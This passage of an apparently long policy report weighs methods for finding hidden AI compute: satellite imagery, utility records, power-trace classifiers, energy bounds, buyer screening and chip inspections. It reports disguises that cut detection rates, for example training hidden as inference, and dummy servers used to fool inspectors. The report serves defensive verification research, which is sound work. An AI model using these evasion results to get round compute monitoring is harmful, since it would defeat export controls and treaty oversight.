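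The study suggests that unknown sites would be fairly hard to find. Hyperscale data centres (in the study, those of at least 50 to 100 MW) can look too generic to identify without knowing the location, and smaller ones often occupy ordinary commercial buildings. The study estimates that commercial images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so photographing all of Iran once would cost at least $25 million. A government could afford that, and could save most of the money by searching only near high-voltage lines, but a person or program would then have to check whether each large roof might belong to a data centre.

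The study does not contain the count of 37 new sites totalling more than 48 gigawatts that is also attributed to the federation. That count comes from *Satellite Data Reveals 37 New AI Data Center Sites Under Construction Globally*, an AI-generated article on gentic.news. The article's figures are inconsistent, since it puts the largest site at 1.2 gigawatts and 37 sites of that size would total only 44 gigawatts.

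### Heat from a working site

An ordinary photograph shows how much cooling capacity a site has, but not how much it uses. At Horinger, Epoch AI looked for signs that the cooling was running: condensed water vapour above the towers and coloured smears on the fans. Spinning blades leave these smears because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. In March 2026, one new building had its cooling towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it. Epoch AI didn't count it as operational until May.

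Thermal cameras measure the heat more directly. In January 2026 the British company SatVu released a thermal satellite image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with pixels of 3.5 metres. SatVu says the image distinguishes running sections of the campus from dormant ones by the heat of their rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards (Lagonsin, 2026, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*). SatVu sells such images, and its announcement did not compare the image with the mine's power records. The claim is still plausible, because machines that draw tens of megawatts give off a lot of heat.

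The site also illustrates a limit of the method. Rockdale mines bitcoin, and its chillers and transformers warm up under load just as an AI data centre's do. The image is therefore evidence that equipment is running, but it provides very little information about what the equipment computes.

A data centre can be built months before it starts running. A 50 MW building in Vineland, New Jersey, had a reported start date of October 2025. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes drone images from 9 March 2026 that show all its rooftop cooling in place but none of the heat of a working data centre. SynMax's *The Weekly Vulcan Report* dates the first clear sign of operation to a flight on 25 June, when parts of the cooling were warm and about 25 of 62 on-site generators were running. An estimate based on the number of cooling units and the reported start date would have counted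 50 MW of computing at the site for at least five months when it did none.

Analysts also disagree about how to interpret progress at such sites. SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, found possible delays at 40 per cent of AI data centre projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, but the companies denied it. SemiAnalysis, which sells a rival tracking model, calls claims of widespread delay "quite amusing" and says its forecast for the big cloud companies' North American sites had changed by only about 1 per cent in six months. Both firms use satellite images and have a commercial interest in defending their estimates. Estimates for a closed country should have wide error bars, since these firms disagree even about construction in the United States, where permits and company accounts are public.

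### How small a data centre satellites can find

The best available test of searching by image alone is small. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a program that classifies buildings in satellite images as data centres or not. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

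The often quoted limit of 10 MW is therefore softer than it sounds. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit for this classifier could lie anywhere in between, and Koopmanschap and Barten add that a more determined search might find smaller sites. Perfect scores on small samples are also weak evidence of perfection. If a classifier finds all $n$ sites in a test, its true detection rate could still, at 95 per cent confidence, be as low as about

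$$1 - \frac{3}{n}$$

With 20 sites, that is 85 per cent. No operator in the sample was trying to hide its site. The detection rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, which Koopmanschap and Barten don't report, because a program could find every data centre by labelling every building as one.

Their physical argument for a limit near 10 MW is stronger than the test. A data centre of that size fits on about 2,000 square metres of ground but needs tall cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, which only make economic sense above 5 to 10 MW. Among American commercial buildings of more than 18,500 square metres, 43 per cent have a cooling tower. Among smaller ones it is 3 per cent, and most of those have modest rooftop units. A row of big towers beside a small building is therefore odd enough to notice. Below that size the oddity disappears, as their analysis of four facility sizes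 shows:

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling seen from above | Where else it appears | Search by satellite, if nobody is hiding the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Power stations, heavy industry | Reliable |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Ground-mounted towers or large chiller plant | Industrial plants, very large buildings | Mostly works |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Hard |
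| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | Doesn't work |

The smallest of these facilities fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Aerial photographs are sharper than satellite images and can be taken at an angle, but they show only the outside, and the aircraft needs permission to fly there. Amazon's fanless buildings, whose tens of thousands of chips should need more than 10 MW, are a reason to doubt the upper rows of the table as well.

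The table is discouraging for the cases discussed here. The thousand or so chips that a large mining farm could buy in a year and the 750 H100s in the new American rule both belong in the third row. A cluster big enough for a GPT-4-sized training run is at the limit of what a search would find. Deliberate concealment weakens all these methods, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

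### What electricity records add

A utility knows how much power it supplies to a data centre, so it doesn't have to estimate this from the cooling equipment. Estimates based on the cooling equipment at Colossus, in Memphis, ranged from roughly 200 to 500 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The city's utility announced that the site was receiving 150 MW and had asked for another 150 MW.

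The local distributor has a data centre's meter readings. The grid operator knows about every large connection, often before construction starts, because the developer has to ask for the capacity. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, has published lists of large new loads, and Epoch AI uses them. A utility can also measure a site's power use hour by hour, while a count of cooling units gives only its capacity.

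The distributor's records don't include power that never passes through the grid. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes a data centre in Virginia that has run entirely on its own gas turbines since September 2025, because the utility couldn't connect it for years. Cleanview expects American data centres to have 3 gigawatts of such capacity by the end of 2026. These developers are building openly, and the turbines are easy to see from above (Cleanview counted nearly 60 at xAI's two sites), so satellite images can reveal sites that are missing from the records.

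A bigger problem is that a foreign government can buy a satellite image of Iran but not Tavanir's meter readings. Iranian officials already use those readings to look for illegal miners, but they would have no reason to report an AI cluster that belonged to the state. Utility records are most useful in a country whose government wants to find diverted chips, such as Malaysia since it began requiring export permits for them.

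Even with the records, an analyst has to work out what is drawing a large, steady load. Most offices and shops can be ruled out because they use far more power by day than at night. The remaining candidates include aluminium smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories at the 10 MW scale, and cold stores, telephone exchanges and large supermarkets at the 1 MW scale. Bitcoin mines are an especially close match. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the US Energy Information Administration, which identified 137 American mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The sites average 75 MW and the largest reach 500 MW, so a search for steady loads the size of an AI data centre would turn up many mines.

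### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a country has 20,000 industrial electricity connections and five of them supply hidden AI sites. An analyst has a test, based on electricity records, that flags 90 per cent of AI sites and 1 per cent of everything else. These numbers are invented for illustration, and 1 per cent is probably generous to the test. With $N$ connections, $h$ hidden sites, detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

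$$\frac{d\,h}{d\,h + f\,(N-h)} = \frac{0.9 \times 5}{0.9 \times 5 + 0.01 \times 19{,}995} \approx 0.022$$

The test flags four or five of the hidden sites and 200 innocent ones, so about one alarm in 45 is real. Most alarms are false because real cases are rare, as they are when a utility searches for home miners. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 4,400.

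The obvious way to reduce false alarms is to check the flagged sites with a second method. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that images and power records are independent, so combining them narrows the list more than either does alone. If an image check also passed 90 per cent of AI sites and wrongly passed only 1 per cent of the rest, the 200 false alarms would fall to two, alongside four real AI sites.

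But the errors aren't fully independent, so the image check helps far less than multiplying the two error rates suggests. A cold store's refrigeration draws steady power all day and also needs condensers on the roof. A building wrongly flagged by the meter test is thus more likely than a random building to be wrongly flagged by the image test too. If 30 per cent of the false alarms passed the image check, 60 would remain alongside the four real sites, and only 6 per cent of the flagged buildings would be data centres.

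How much this matters depends on who has to check the candidate sites. A national regulator with the power to enter buildings could visit 200 sites in a few months, but 200 is far too many for a foreign intelligence agency that has to find a human source or another sensor for each one.

### A 20 MW site among Iranian miners

A site in Iran that draws 20 MW would have 13 to 17 MW left for IT equipment after cooling and other overhead, enough for roughly 13,000 to 17,000 H100s. The chips alone would cost $400 million to $520 million at the manufacturer's price. No public evidence suggests that Iran has such a site, but 20 MW makes a good test case because it is just above the size at which Clymer's classifier worked.

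Most of Iran's unlicensed miners draw too little power to be confused with a 20 MW AI site. The sites that Tavanir has raided drew an average of 63 kilowatts, less than 1/300 of that. Large mining farms could be confused with an AI site, but nobody outside Iran knows how many there are. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the 2,000 MW in Tavanir's estimate goes to farms that draw about 20 MW each, which makes 25 farms. Suppose also that 500 factories each draw about 20 MW and that there is one AI site.

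A 1 per cent false-alarm rate now applies only to the factories, and the test flags five of them. It also flags all 25 mines, because it is designed to detect steady demand like theirs. If it flags the AI site too, only one of the 31 alarms is real. Averaging the false-alarm rate over all connections would have hidden that most of the errors come from mining, the industry an investigator most wants to distinguish from AI.

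American cryptocurrency miners often switch off when electricity gets expensive, which makes them identifiable in hourly records of electricity use. Iranian miners who pay little or nothing for power have no reason to switch off, so they can't be identified this way.

Images should help more here than with cold stores. An AI cluster needs stronger cooling than a mining shed, and it usually needs backup generators, especially on a grid as unreliable as Iran's. Rows of generators may therefore be the best of the three clues that Epoch AI uses, although factories in Iran have reason to own generators too. If the image check removed 20 of the 25 mines and three of the five factories, seven false alarms would remain alongside the real AI cluster.

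Thermal images could narrow the list again. A licensed farm should be cold on a July night because of the summer shutdowns. A warm one might be breaking the mining rules, which is common in Iran, or might not be mining at all. SatVu says its satellites can take thermal images at night, but nobody has published a test of using them this way.

A Tavanir inspector could check the eight remaining buildings for AI servers within a week, since racks of mining machines look nothing like them. An analyst abroad, unable to go inside, would still have eight candidates. The state might also have put a small cluster inside one of the cryptocurrency mines the analyst had already ruled out.

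### Tracking chips or finding buildings

Searching for buildings fails when data centres are small, so many proposals for monitoring AI rely on tracking the chips themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten base their argument for this on how few companies control the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only three firms make that memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. An authority could therefore register each new AI chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to the data centre where it will run.

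This method has the advantage of working regardless of cluster size. A thousand missing chips show up as a thousand missing entries, whether they are in one hall or spread across fifty offices. Satellite images would be hard to use for finding the chips in a single hall, and they would have no realistic chance of revealing them across fifty offices.

Chip tracking is also better suited to how chips are diverted. Smugglers don't need a secret building. A company in Shanghai can put smuggled servers in a rented room of an ordinary, publicly known data centre, and what breaks American law is how the servers got there. If the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate were in clusters of 300, they would be spread over 2,200 sites drawing about 0.3 MW each. Nobody could find those sites in satellite images, and finding the buildings wouldn't reveal the smuggling anyway.

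Tracking starts too late for chips that have already gone missing, because a new registry would contain only chips made after it opened and any existing ones their owners chose to declare. Koopmanschap and Barten accept this and say that a search for hidden capacity would still be necessary when an agreement begins. They assess only whether tracking is technically possible. In practice, it also needs cooperation from manufacturers, every government along the route and, for Huawei's chips, China.

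Satellites can monitor a state without its consent, which is their great strength against a state like Iran or North Korea that would refuse inspectors and ignore a registry. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that intrusive methods, especially on-site inspections, raise objections about privacy and sovereignty, and argues for layering several imperfect methods so that each covers the others' gaps. This works only if a site that evades one layer has a fair chance of being caught by the next. Satellites and power records both miss a small cluster in a busy city because it is small, so a third method that depends on size would add little. A chip registry adds more because it fails for other reasons, such as false paperwork.

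Analysts can also check satellite images against chip records. If a building has cooling for only a fifth of the chips its owner claims to run there, the discrepancy is far larger than Epoch AI's usual error. Smaller discrepancies are too close to that error to detect. If 20,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 processors were missing from its data centres, an analyst couldn't detect the 15 per cent gap from the cooling units, because the estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure only four times out of five.

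## Telling what a data centre computes from its power draw

Cooling units and daily meter readings can show that a building uses 20 MW around the clock, but the building could be a bitcoin mine, a cold store or an AI cluster. Readings taken several times a second may distinguish them, because training a model makes a data centre's electricity use rise and fall in a regular rhythm. Five studies from 2026 tested how much these records, called power traces, can reveal about the computing work that produced them. None used readings from a real data centre's electricity supply.

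### The rhythm of training

A large model trains on thousands of chips. Each chip uses its own share of the examples to calculate how the model's numbers should change. The chips then exchange their results, update the model and start the next round together. They draw the most power while they calculate and less while they wait for the exchange.

Ko and Zhu (2025) modelled this cycle in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* to study its effect on power grids. In their model, the cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, calculation takes up 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle, and power falls by about 30 per cent during the exchange.

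The rhythm is visible from outside because the chips keep time with each other. If each of $N$ chips varies its draw by $\Delta P$, the swing in the total is roughly

$$N \times \Delta P \ \text{ if they move together,} \qquad \sqrt{N} \times \Delta P \ \text{ if they move independently}$$

When the power draw of an H100 running at 700 watts drops by 30 per cent, it falls by 210 watts. A thousand H100s doing this in step produce a swing of 210 kilowatts, compared with less than 7 kilowatts if they vary independently. A larger training run should therefore stand out more clearly.

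Published descriptions of the cycle disagree about its size and even its direction. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) describes chips dropping almost to idle during the exchange, while *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes a brief spike as traffic fills the links between machines. The systems may simply differ. The disagreement matters for a detector that looks for a particular shape, but not for one that looks for repetition.

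### Serving users and mining

A data centre that serves users runs a trained model to answer their requests, a process called inference. Requests arrive at different times and take different amounts of work, and at every step the software adds new requests to the shared batch and removes finished ones. So power draw still fluctuates a lot, but not at regular intervals.

Over days and weeks, the power used for serving rises and falls with user demand, while training runs near full power for days or months, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). Hourly meter readings could therefore help to distinguish serving from training, but training would look like any other steady industrial load, including a mine.

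Cryptocurrency mining has neither pattern, because each machine makes its guesses without waiting for the others. The small fluctuations of thousands of machines mostly cancel out, so total power draw stays flat until somebody switches machines off. *Nuclear fusion for AI* (2026) rates mining sites as the most flexible electricity users among the data centres it compares, because their calculations are simple.

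A fast power trace should therefore distinguish a bitcoin mine from a training cluster quite easily. This is an inference from how the machines work. None of the five studies measured a bitcoin mining machine, though one included cryptocurrency mining on graphics processors.

### Readings at the chip

The most detailed readings come from a probe beside the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the cables that power a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. In most of their 930 five-second recordings, the chip was training or running one of 17 openly available AI models. In the rest, it was doing one of 25 other things, such as sorting numbers or sitting idle.

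A classifier then sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work. It was right 97 per cent of the time on AI models that were not in its own training data. Always answering "training" would have been right for 55 per cent of the recordings.

A single chip doesn't exchange results with other chips, so the classifier relies mainly on a brief dip in power at the end of each training round. The dip occurs when the chip updates the model, a step that depends more on memory than on arithmetic. The classifier was still 95 per cent accurate at 38,000 readings a second, but ordinary building meters take readings far less often.

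Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four different ways. They tested a classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. An extra rule aimed at the power dip raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent in the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the effect on speed.

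The inference recordings covered only the reading of prompts and left out the generation of answers, which takes up much of a real service's time. The 97 per cent figure is therefore evidence that the probe can separate two specific kinds of work on one chip, but a busy commercial service would be a harder test.

A second method needs no probe, because Nvidia's chips already report their power draw, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and data traffic. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia processor, with up to eight processors working together. The runs included 867 for training, 352 for inference and 36 for cryptocurrency mining.

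Their classifier distinguished training from all other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It also worked on processor models it had no data from, with at least 99.4 per cent accuracy when the work was undisguised. Slower readings were enough partly because the classifier used nine of them, including memory use and data traffic, which provide much information about a chip's work that a power reading alone does not.

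Some disguises lowered accuracy more than others. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise, each against a classifier trained on the others. Accuracy averaged 92.2 per cent, and was at least 99.6 per cent when several processors trained together, the most important case for large models. It fell to between 43 and 87 per cent for the hardest disguises, whose designers had seen how an earlier version of the classifier worked.

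The false-alarm rate was 3.06 per cent. If that rate applied to every 30-second stretch, a chip running only innocent programs would set off about 88 false alarms a day. A real monitor would combine many readings before raising an alarm, but that wouldn't correct repeated mistakes about the same innocent program.

The larger difficulty is that these readings pass through software the data centre's operator controls, so a dishonest operator could send false ones. Rahman and Tajdari's method would need tamper-resistant sensors, signed readings and protected monitoring software, which manufacturers have yet to build. The method is more practical for a cloud company checking its own customers, because the company controls the machines.

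### A meter on the building's supply

An inspector could more easily meter the cable that feeds a hall or a whole building. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether the training rhythm would still be detectable there. They had no facility data, so they generated traces from Ko and Zhu's model of training and their own model of inference.

The rhythm of a training run's power draw is hard to detect because it drifts. Each round ends only when the slowest chip has finished, so one overheated processor or congested link can slow the whole run for minutes or hours. A test for a single fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of training runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23 per cent when it drifted by 0.4 rounds a second.

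The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy:

1. Cut a five-minute trace into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
2. Measure how strongly each frequency stands out in each piece.
3. Find the best path through the pieces, with a penalty for each jump in frequency. A real rhythm leaves a strong, slowly moving line, while inference leaves only scattered peaks.
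4. Raise an alarm if the path scores higher than 99 per cent of traces without a large training run.

This method found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, even when the rhythm wandered widely.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. Averaging over a full second lowered detection just as much, because each reading then combined the high and low parts of a one-second round. A meter that filters out fast changes before each reading would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the same range of rhythms.

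A new meter could easily meet these requirements, but existing meters often don't. A utility's billing meter may store only one value every 15 minutes or every hour. Grid operators' telemetry typically arrives every few seconds, and *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes* proposes looking for large AI jobs in it. That is too slow to follow each round directly, but it could show longer pauses, or several sites whose power draw changes together because they share a job.

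A 1 per cent false-alarm rate sounds low, but a day contains 288 five-minute windows, so an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues deal with this by adding up evidence over time. If a share $p$ of innocent traces would score at least as high as the one observed, that window gets the value

$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

The monitor multiplies the values together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window gets a value of 5 if only 1 in 100 innocent traces would match its score, so five such windows in a row are enough to raise an alarm ($5^5 = 3{,}125$). An ordinary window usually has a value below 1, which lowers the product. In 2,000 simulated innocent days, this rule raised three false alarms.

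The same researchers tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, and detection stayed at 95 per cent or above in 43 of them. The most effective disguise, a later variant, cut detection to 27 per cent of five-minute windows. Over a day, the cumulative rule still caught 87 per cent of those runs, but most of the rest would have escaped however long monitoring continued. In a small experiment on one real chip, training a model to the same standard with that disguise took 93 per cent more computing. Nobody has measured how much extra computing a large model would need.

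All the detection rates depend on how realistic the simulated traces are. Ko and Zhu based their model on published measurements but couldn't test it numerically against a real facility, because companies keep such data private. Kimpson and colleagues did not check their model of inference against measured traces, so it has even less support. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the true false-alarm rate will be higher. A single real chip is also a poor substitute for a facility, because on one A100 the rhythm changed the power by only about 0.4 per cent.

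Other equipment and programs also cause regular swings in power draw. The A100's power controller produces them at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second when its load varies. Some scientific programs work in rounds, as does inference on large batches of stored questions. An operator may also install batteries to protect the grid from the swings of training. These would smooth the power trace, so the inspector would need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

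The meter's position matters most when AI chips share a site with other machines. The thousand or so chips that a 100 MW mining farm could buy with a year's income would produce a swing of about 200 kilowatts, or 0.2 per cent of the farm's load. Kimpson and colleagues assumed random meter noise of about 0.5 per cent, so an inspector couldn't detect the swing from a single reading at the farm's main supply. Combining thousands of readings might still reveal the rhythm, but the simulations didn't cover a share this small. A meter on the supply to each hall would work much better.

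### Checking declared work

If the operator declares what the chips do, an inspector can record the power use of that work and look for anything that differs from it, and so might not need to recognise training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this with a probe on one H200 and 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared activities were processing prompts, generating answers and sitting idle.

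The monitor learned only from declared work, yet it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a separate day of recordings, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. Kimpson's count of 188 includes 47 episodes that began when an alarm was already on.

The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was busy for only 28 minutes of that time. It raised no alarms while the chip was busy, but 28 minutes is too short a test to rule out a rate of about six alarms an hour during normal service.

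This approach depends heavily on the reference, the set of recordings that defines permitted work. Kimpson found that mistakes in it have very different consequences:

- If idle time was missing from the reference altogether, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the idle time. The inspector would notice at once.
- If the monitor hadn't learned what idle time looks like but idle recordings helped to set its alarm threshold, it missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work. Nothing would tell the inspector that it had failed.
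- If the reference itself contained training, the monitor could also miss hidden training without any warning.

The inspector therefore has to watch the reference recordings being made and then test the monitor with work known to be training. The recordings have to cover more than one day. In one check, a monitor using a reference recorded in a few minutes on one day wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same declared work on other days.

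An alarm means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. The monitor raised alarms almost continuously during scientific calculations unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which prompts an inquiry but may have an innocent explanation.

The study also provides a rare outside test of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers. On Kimpson's recordings, the version trained to resist disguise mislabelled all the prompt-reading as training. The original version mislabelled only 2.4 per cent of it but missed one kind of hidden training completely. Kimpson's equipment and settings differed from Gargiulo and Kulp's, so these results don't contradict their 97 per cent figure, but they do suggest that an inspector can't take a classifier from one laboratory and rely on it elsewhere.

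Kimpson used a single small AI model, but a commercial service might run hundreds. A hall declared to contain only bitcoin mining machines could be much easier to check, because the machines do one thing and the reference would be short. Nobody has published such a test, though it would help show whether power draw can reveal AI clusters inside mining farms.

### How much computing a meter can rule out

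A treaty or licence might limit the amount of computing rather than the kind. Every operation uses energy, so an inspector could try to work backwards from the electricity. The basic relation is

$$P = r \times F + P_0$$

where $P$ is the power, $r$ the energy per operation, $F$ the number of operations per second, and $P_0$ the overhead, such as power that the chip draws when idle.

However, $r$ isn't fixed. A chip uses energy when its circuits switch between 0 and 1, so the energy needed for a multiplication depends on the numbers in it and on how many bits represent each one. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this on Nvidia A100s in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. For 16-bit numbers, which are common in AI, one operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Across all the number formats they tested, the energy per operation varied by a factor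 of about 25.

Suppose a chip draws 300 watts, of which 80 are overhead. The remaining 220 watts pay for either of these workloads:

| Energy per operation | Operations per second | Power for computing | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 picojoules | 100 trillion | 220 W | 300 W |
| 1.1 picojoules | 200 trillion | 220 W | 300 W |

The A100's maximum for this format is 312 trillion operations a second, so both are possible. One involves twice as much computing as the other but gives the same meter reading, so a more precise meter wouldn't help distinguish them.

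Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how much undeclared computing could escape notice. The inspector has to accept any reading that honest work could have produced, including the highest. If the declared work actually used less energy than that, the difference could have powered something else. With $C$ declared operations, the hidden number is at most

$$\frac{(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}})\,C + \Delta E_0}{r_{\text{hidden}}}$$

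where $r_{\text{high}}$ and $r_{\text{low}}$ are the limits for declared work, $\Delta E_0$ is the uncertainty in the overhead energy, and $r_{\text{hidden}}$ is the least that a hidden operation could cost. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

In the worst case, the hidden computing equals 1.16 times the machine's full capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 1 because the calculation allows for hidden operations in a format that runs twice as fast. In that case, declared work takes up 42 per cent of the time, and hidden work in the other 58 per cent can reach $0.58 \times 2 = 1.16$ times that capacity.

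The figure of 1.16 is a theoretical ceiling that assumes every uncertain quantity takes its least favourable value at once, which may be impossible. In an experiment on a real chip, the researchers hid computing equal to 0.41 of capacity without exceeding the permitted energy, so the true limit for this chip is between 0.41 and 1.16.

More information brings the ceiling down. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

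| What the inspector knows or can assume | Hidden computing, as a multiple of declared capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again on trusted chips | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two AI workloads that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| The overhead is that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

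The second row is hard to achieve. Energy per operation depends on the chip's voltage and clock speed, so the inspector must know the settings at which the work originally ran, and no method for checking them is ready for use. Without that knowledge, running the work again leaves the ceiling at about 1. The 0.34 also assumes that the trusted chips use nearly the same energy as the monitored ones. The energy use of four A100s agreed to within 2 to 3 per cent, but the researchers didn't compare different chip models.

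A GPT-4-sized training run on 10,000 H100s takes three months at 0.40 of their peak speed. If hidden work has to use 16-bit numbers, as training probably does, the worst-case ceiling falls from 1.16 to 0.66. That is still above 0.40, so an energy reading alone might not rule out the whole run. At 0.059 of peak speed, the same run would take about 20 months.

This comparison applies results from one chip model to a large site that uses another, and nobody has shown that this is valid. Kimpson and colleagues' calculation does not cover a whole facility, where an operator could divide the work among chips in many ways. They also read the energy from the chip's own counter. An external meter would also count the energy used for cooling and lost in power conversion, which adds to the uncertainty.

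A few minutes of meter data may be enough to detect a large, undisguised training run from the rhythm of its power draw, but the total energy used may leave the run's size very uncertain even after a year of metering.

### Where a meter could be used

To use any of these methods, an inspector must already know where the site is and be able to install a meter the operator can't alter. Those conditions could exist under an international agreement, or in a country such as Malaysia if its government wanted to check the data centres it hosts. The probes that gave the most detailed results would require access to individual servers, while a meter on the building's supply reveals much less about the operator's business.

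Iran and North Korea would almost certainly refuse both. Tavanir, Iran's state power company, could probably use fast meters to tell cryptocurrency mines from AI clusters, but outsiders wouldn't see those readings, just as they don't see its ordinary ones.

Measuring from a distance looks unpromising at this scale. Ko and Zhu simulated how power swings from very large AI sites could spread through North American grids. But a 20 MW site in Iran would produce a swing of roughly 4 or 5 MW in a national system of about 40,000 MW, or about 0.01 per cent. No one has detected a data centre that small from far across a grid in a public test, and the observer would still need instruments connected to the network.

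A power trace also can't establish that anyone has broken an export rule. Smuggled and licensed H200s draw power in the same way, and a power pattern typical of training doesn't identify the customer who rented the chips. The American rule on remote access generally applies whether the customer trains models or serves them. Even with perfect power data, an inspector would still need the chips' serial numbers and the customer's name.

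## End-use inspections, location checks and rented computing abroad

When a company sells a server, it knows the buyer's name and the serial number of every chip inside. But the buyer may turn out to be a front for someone else, move the server, or leave it in place and rent it to a customer in Shanghai. Under American law, sellers are expected to spot a front before they ship. Inspectors and location software can check whether servers have moved. An explicit rule on renting has existed only since November 2026.

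### Screening the buyer

A seller isn't responsible for everything its customers do later. Nvidia or a server maker is liable for a diverted resale only if it had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain. To stop sellers from staying ignorant on purpose, BIS publishes warning signs that oblige them to ask questions before shipping. Several of these matter for data centres:

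- The order doesn't fit the buyer's business or stated needs.
- The buyer wants a configuration that wouldn't suit the place where it says the servers will run.
- The site lacks the power and cooling for the chips.
- The data centre can't or won't explain how it checks its own customers, including whether Chinese or other restricted owners control any of them.

Under the new rule on remote access, a data centre's silence is a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight reads the rule more strictly, and thinks the silence creates a presumption that the exporter knew of the forbidden use.

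An ordinary check covers the buyer's name, address, date of incorporation and accounts. For risky sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose adding the owners, the directors and the location of the computers, and using software to compare these details with American sanctions and export lists. A front company whose records are in order can still pass. Megaspeed launched in 2023, but Qazinform reported that BIS didn't put it on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, so a search of that list before then would not have found it.

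Nvidia also sells much of its hardware through a few large distributors, who supply many small resellers. The company that screens buyers may therefore never deal with the final customer.

### Counting chips on site

An inspector visiting a data centre compares the serial numbers on the machines with a list of what should be there. BIS often doesn't have a good list, because its licence and export records show the total companies have shipped over time, and its general record-keeping rules don't require data centres to keep an inventory.

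With a good list, an inspector can learn a lot from a small sample. If a share $m$ of the listed chips has gone, and the inspector asks to see $n$ of them at random, the chance that at least one is missing is

$$1 - (1 - m)^n$$

If 20,000 of 136,000 chips are missing, about 15 per cent, an inspector who checks 20 serial numbers at random has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1 per cent are missing, the chance falls to 18 per cent, and the inspector would need to check about 300 to raise it to 95 per cent. The serial numbers must come from the seller's list, because a sample taken from the racks can't include a missing chip.

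The calculation also assumes that the chips shown to inspectors are real. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants put serial-number stickers on dummy servers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald rate site visits as highly effective, but this rating rests on their judgement and looks generous after that case. They recommend checking the people guiding the visit against names submitted in advance and making sure that the equipment runs. Better still, inspectors can verify a powered-on chip's identity using its built-in secret key, which a sticker can't reproduce.

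Video inspections are cheaper than in-person ones but easier to fake, now that software can generate convincing live video. An auditor can make faking harder by asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to the nearest American embassy or consulate. This would add little to normal maintenance, which already includes replacing failed chips. At an American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of a group of 1,056 Nvidia chips a year because of failures. The deadline is the weak point, because a flight from Hong Kong to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours and a smuggler might get one chip back in time, though returning fifty would be much harder.

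Visits also cover only sites that somebody has declared or discovered. In the 1980s, nuclear inspectors in Iraq concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret weapons programme.

### The inspectors and their budget

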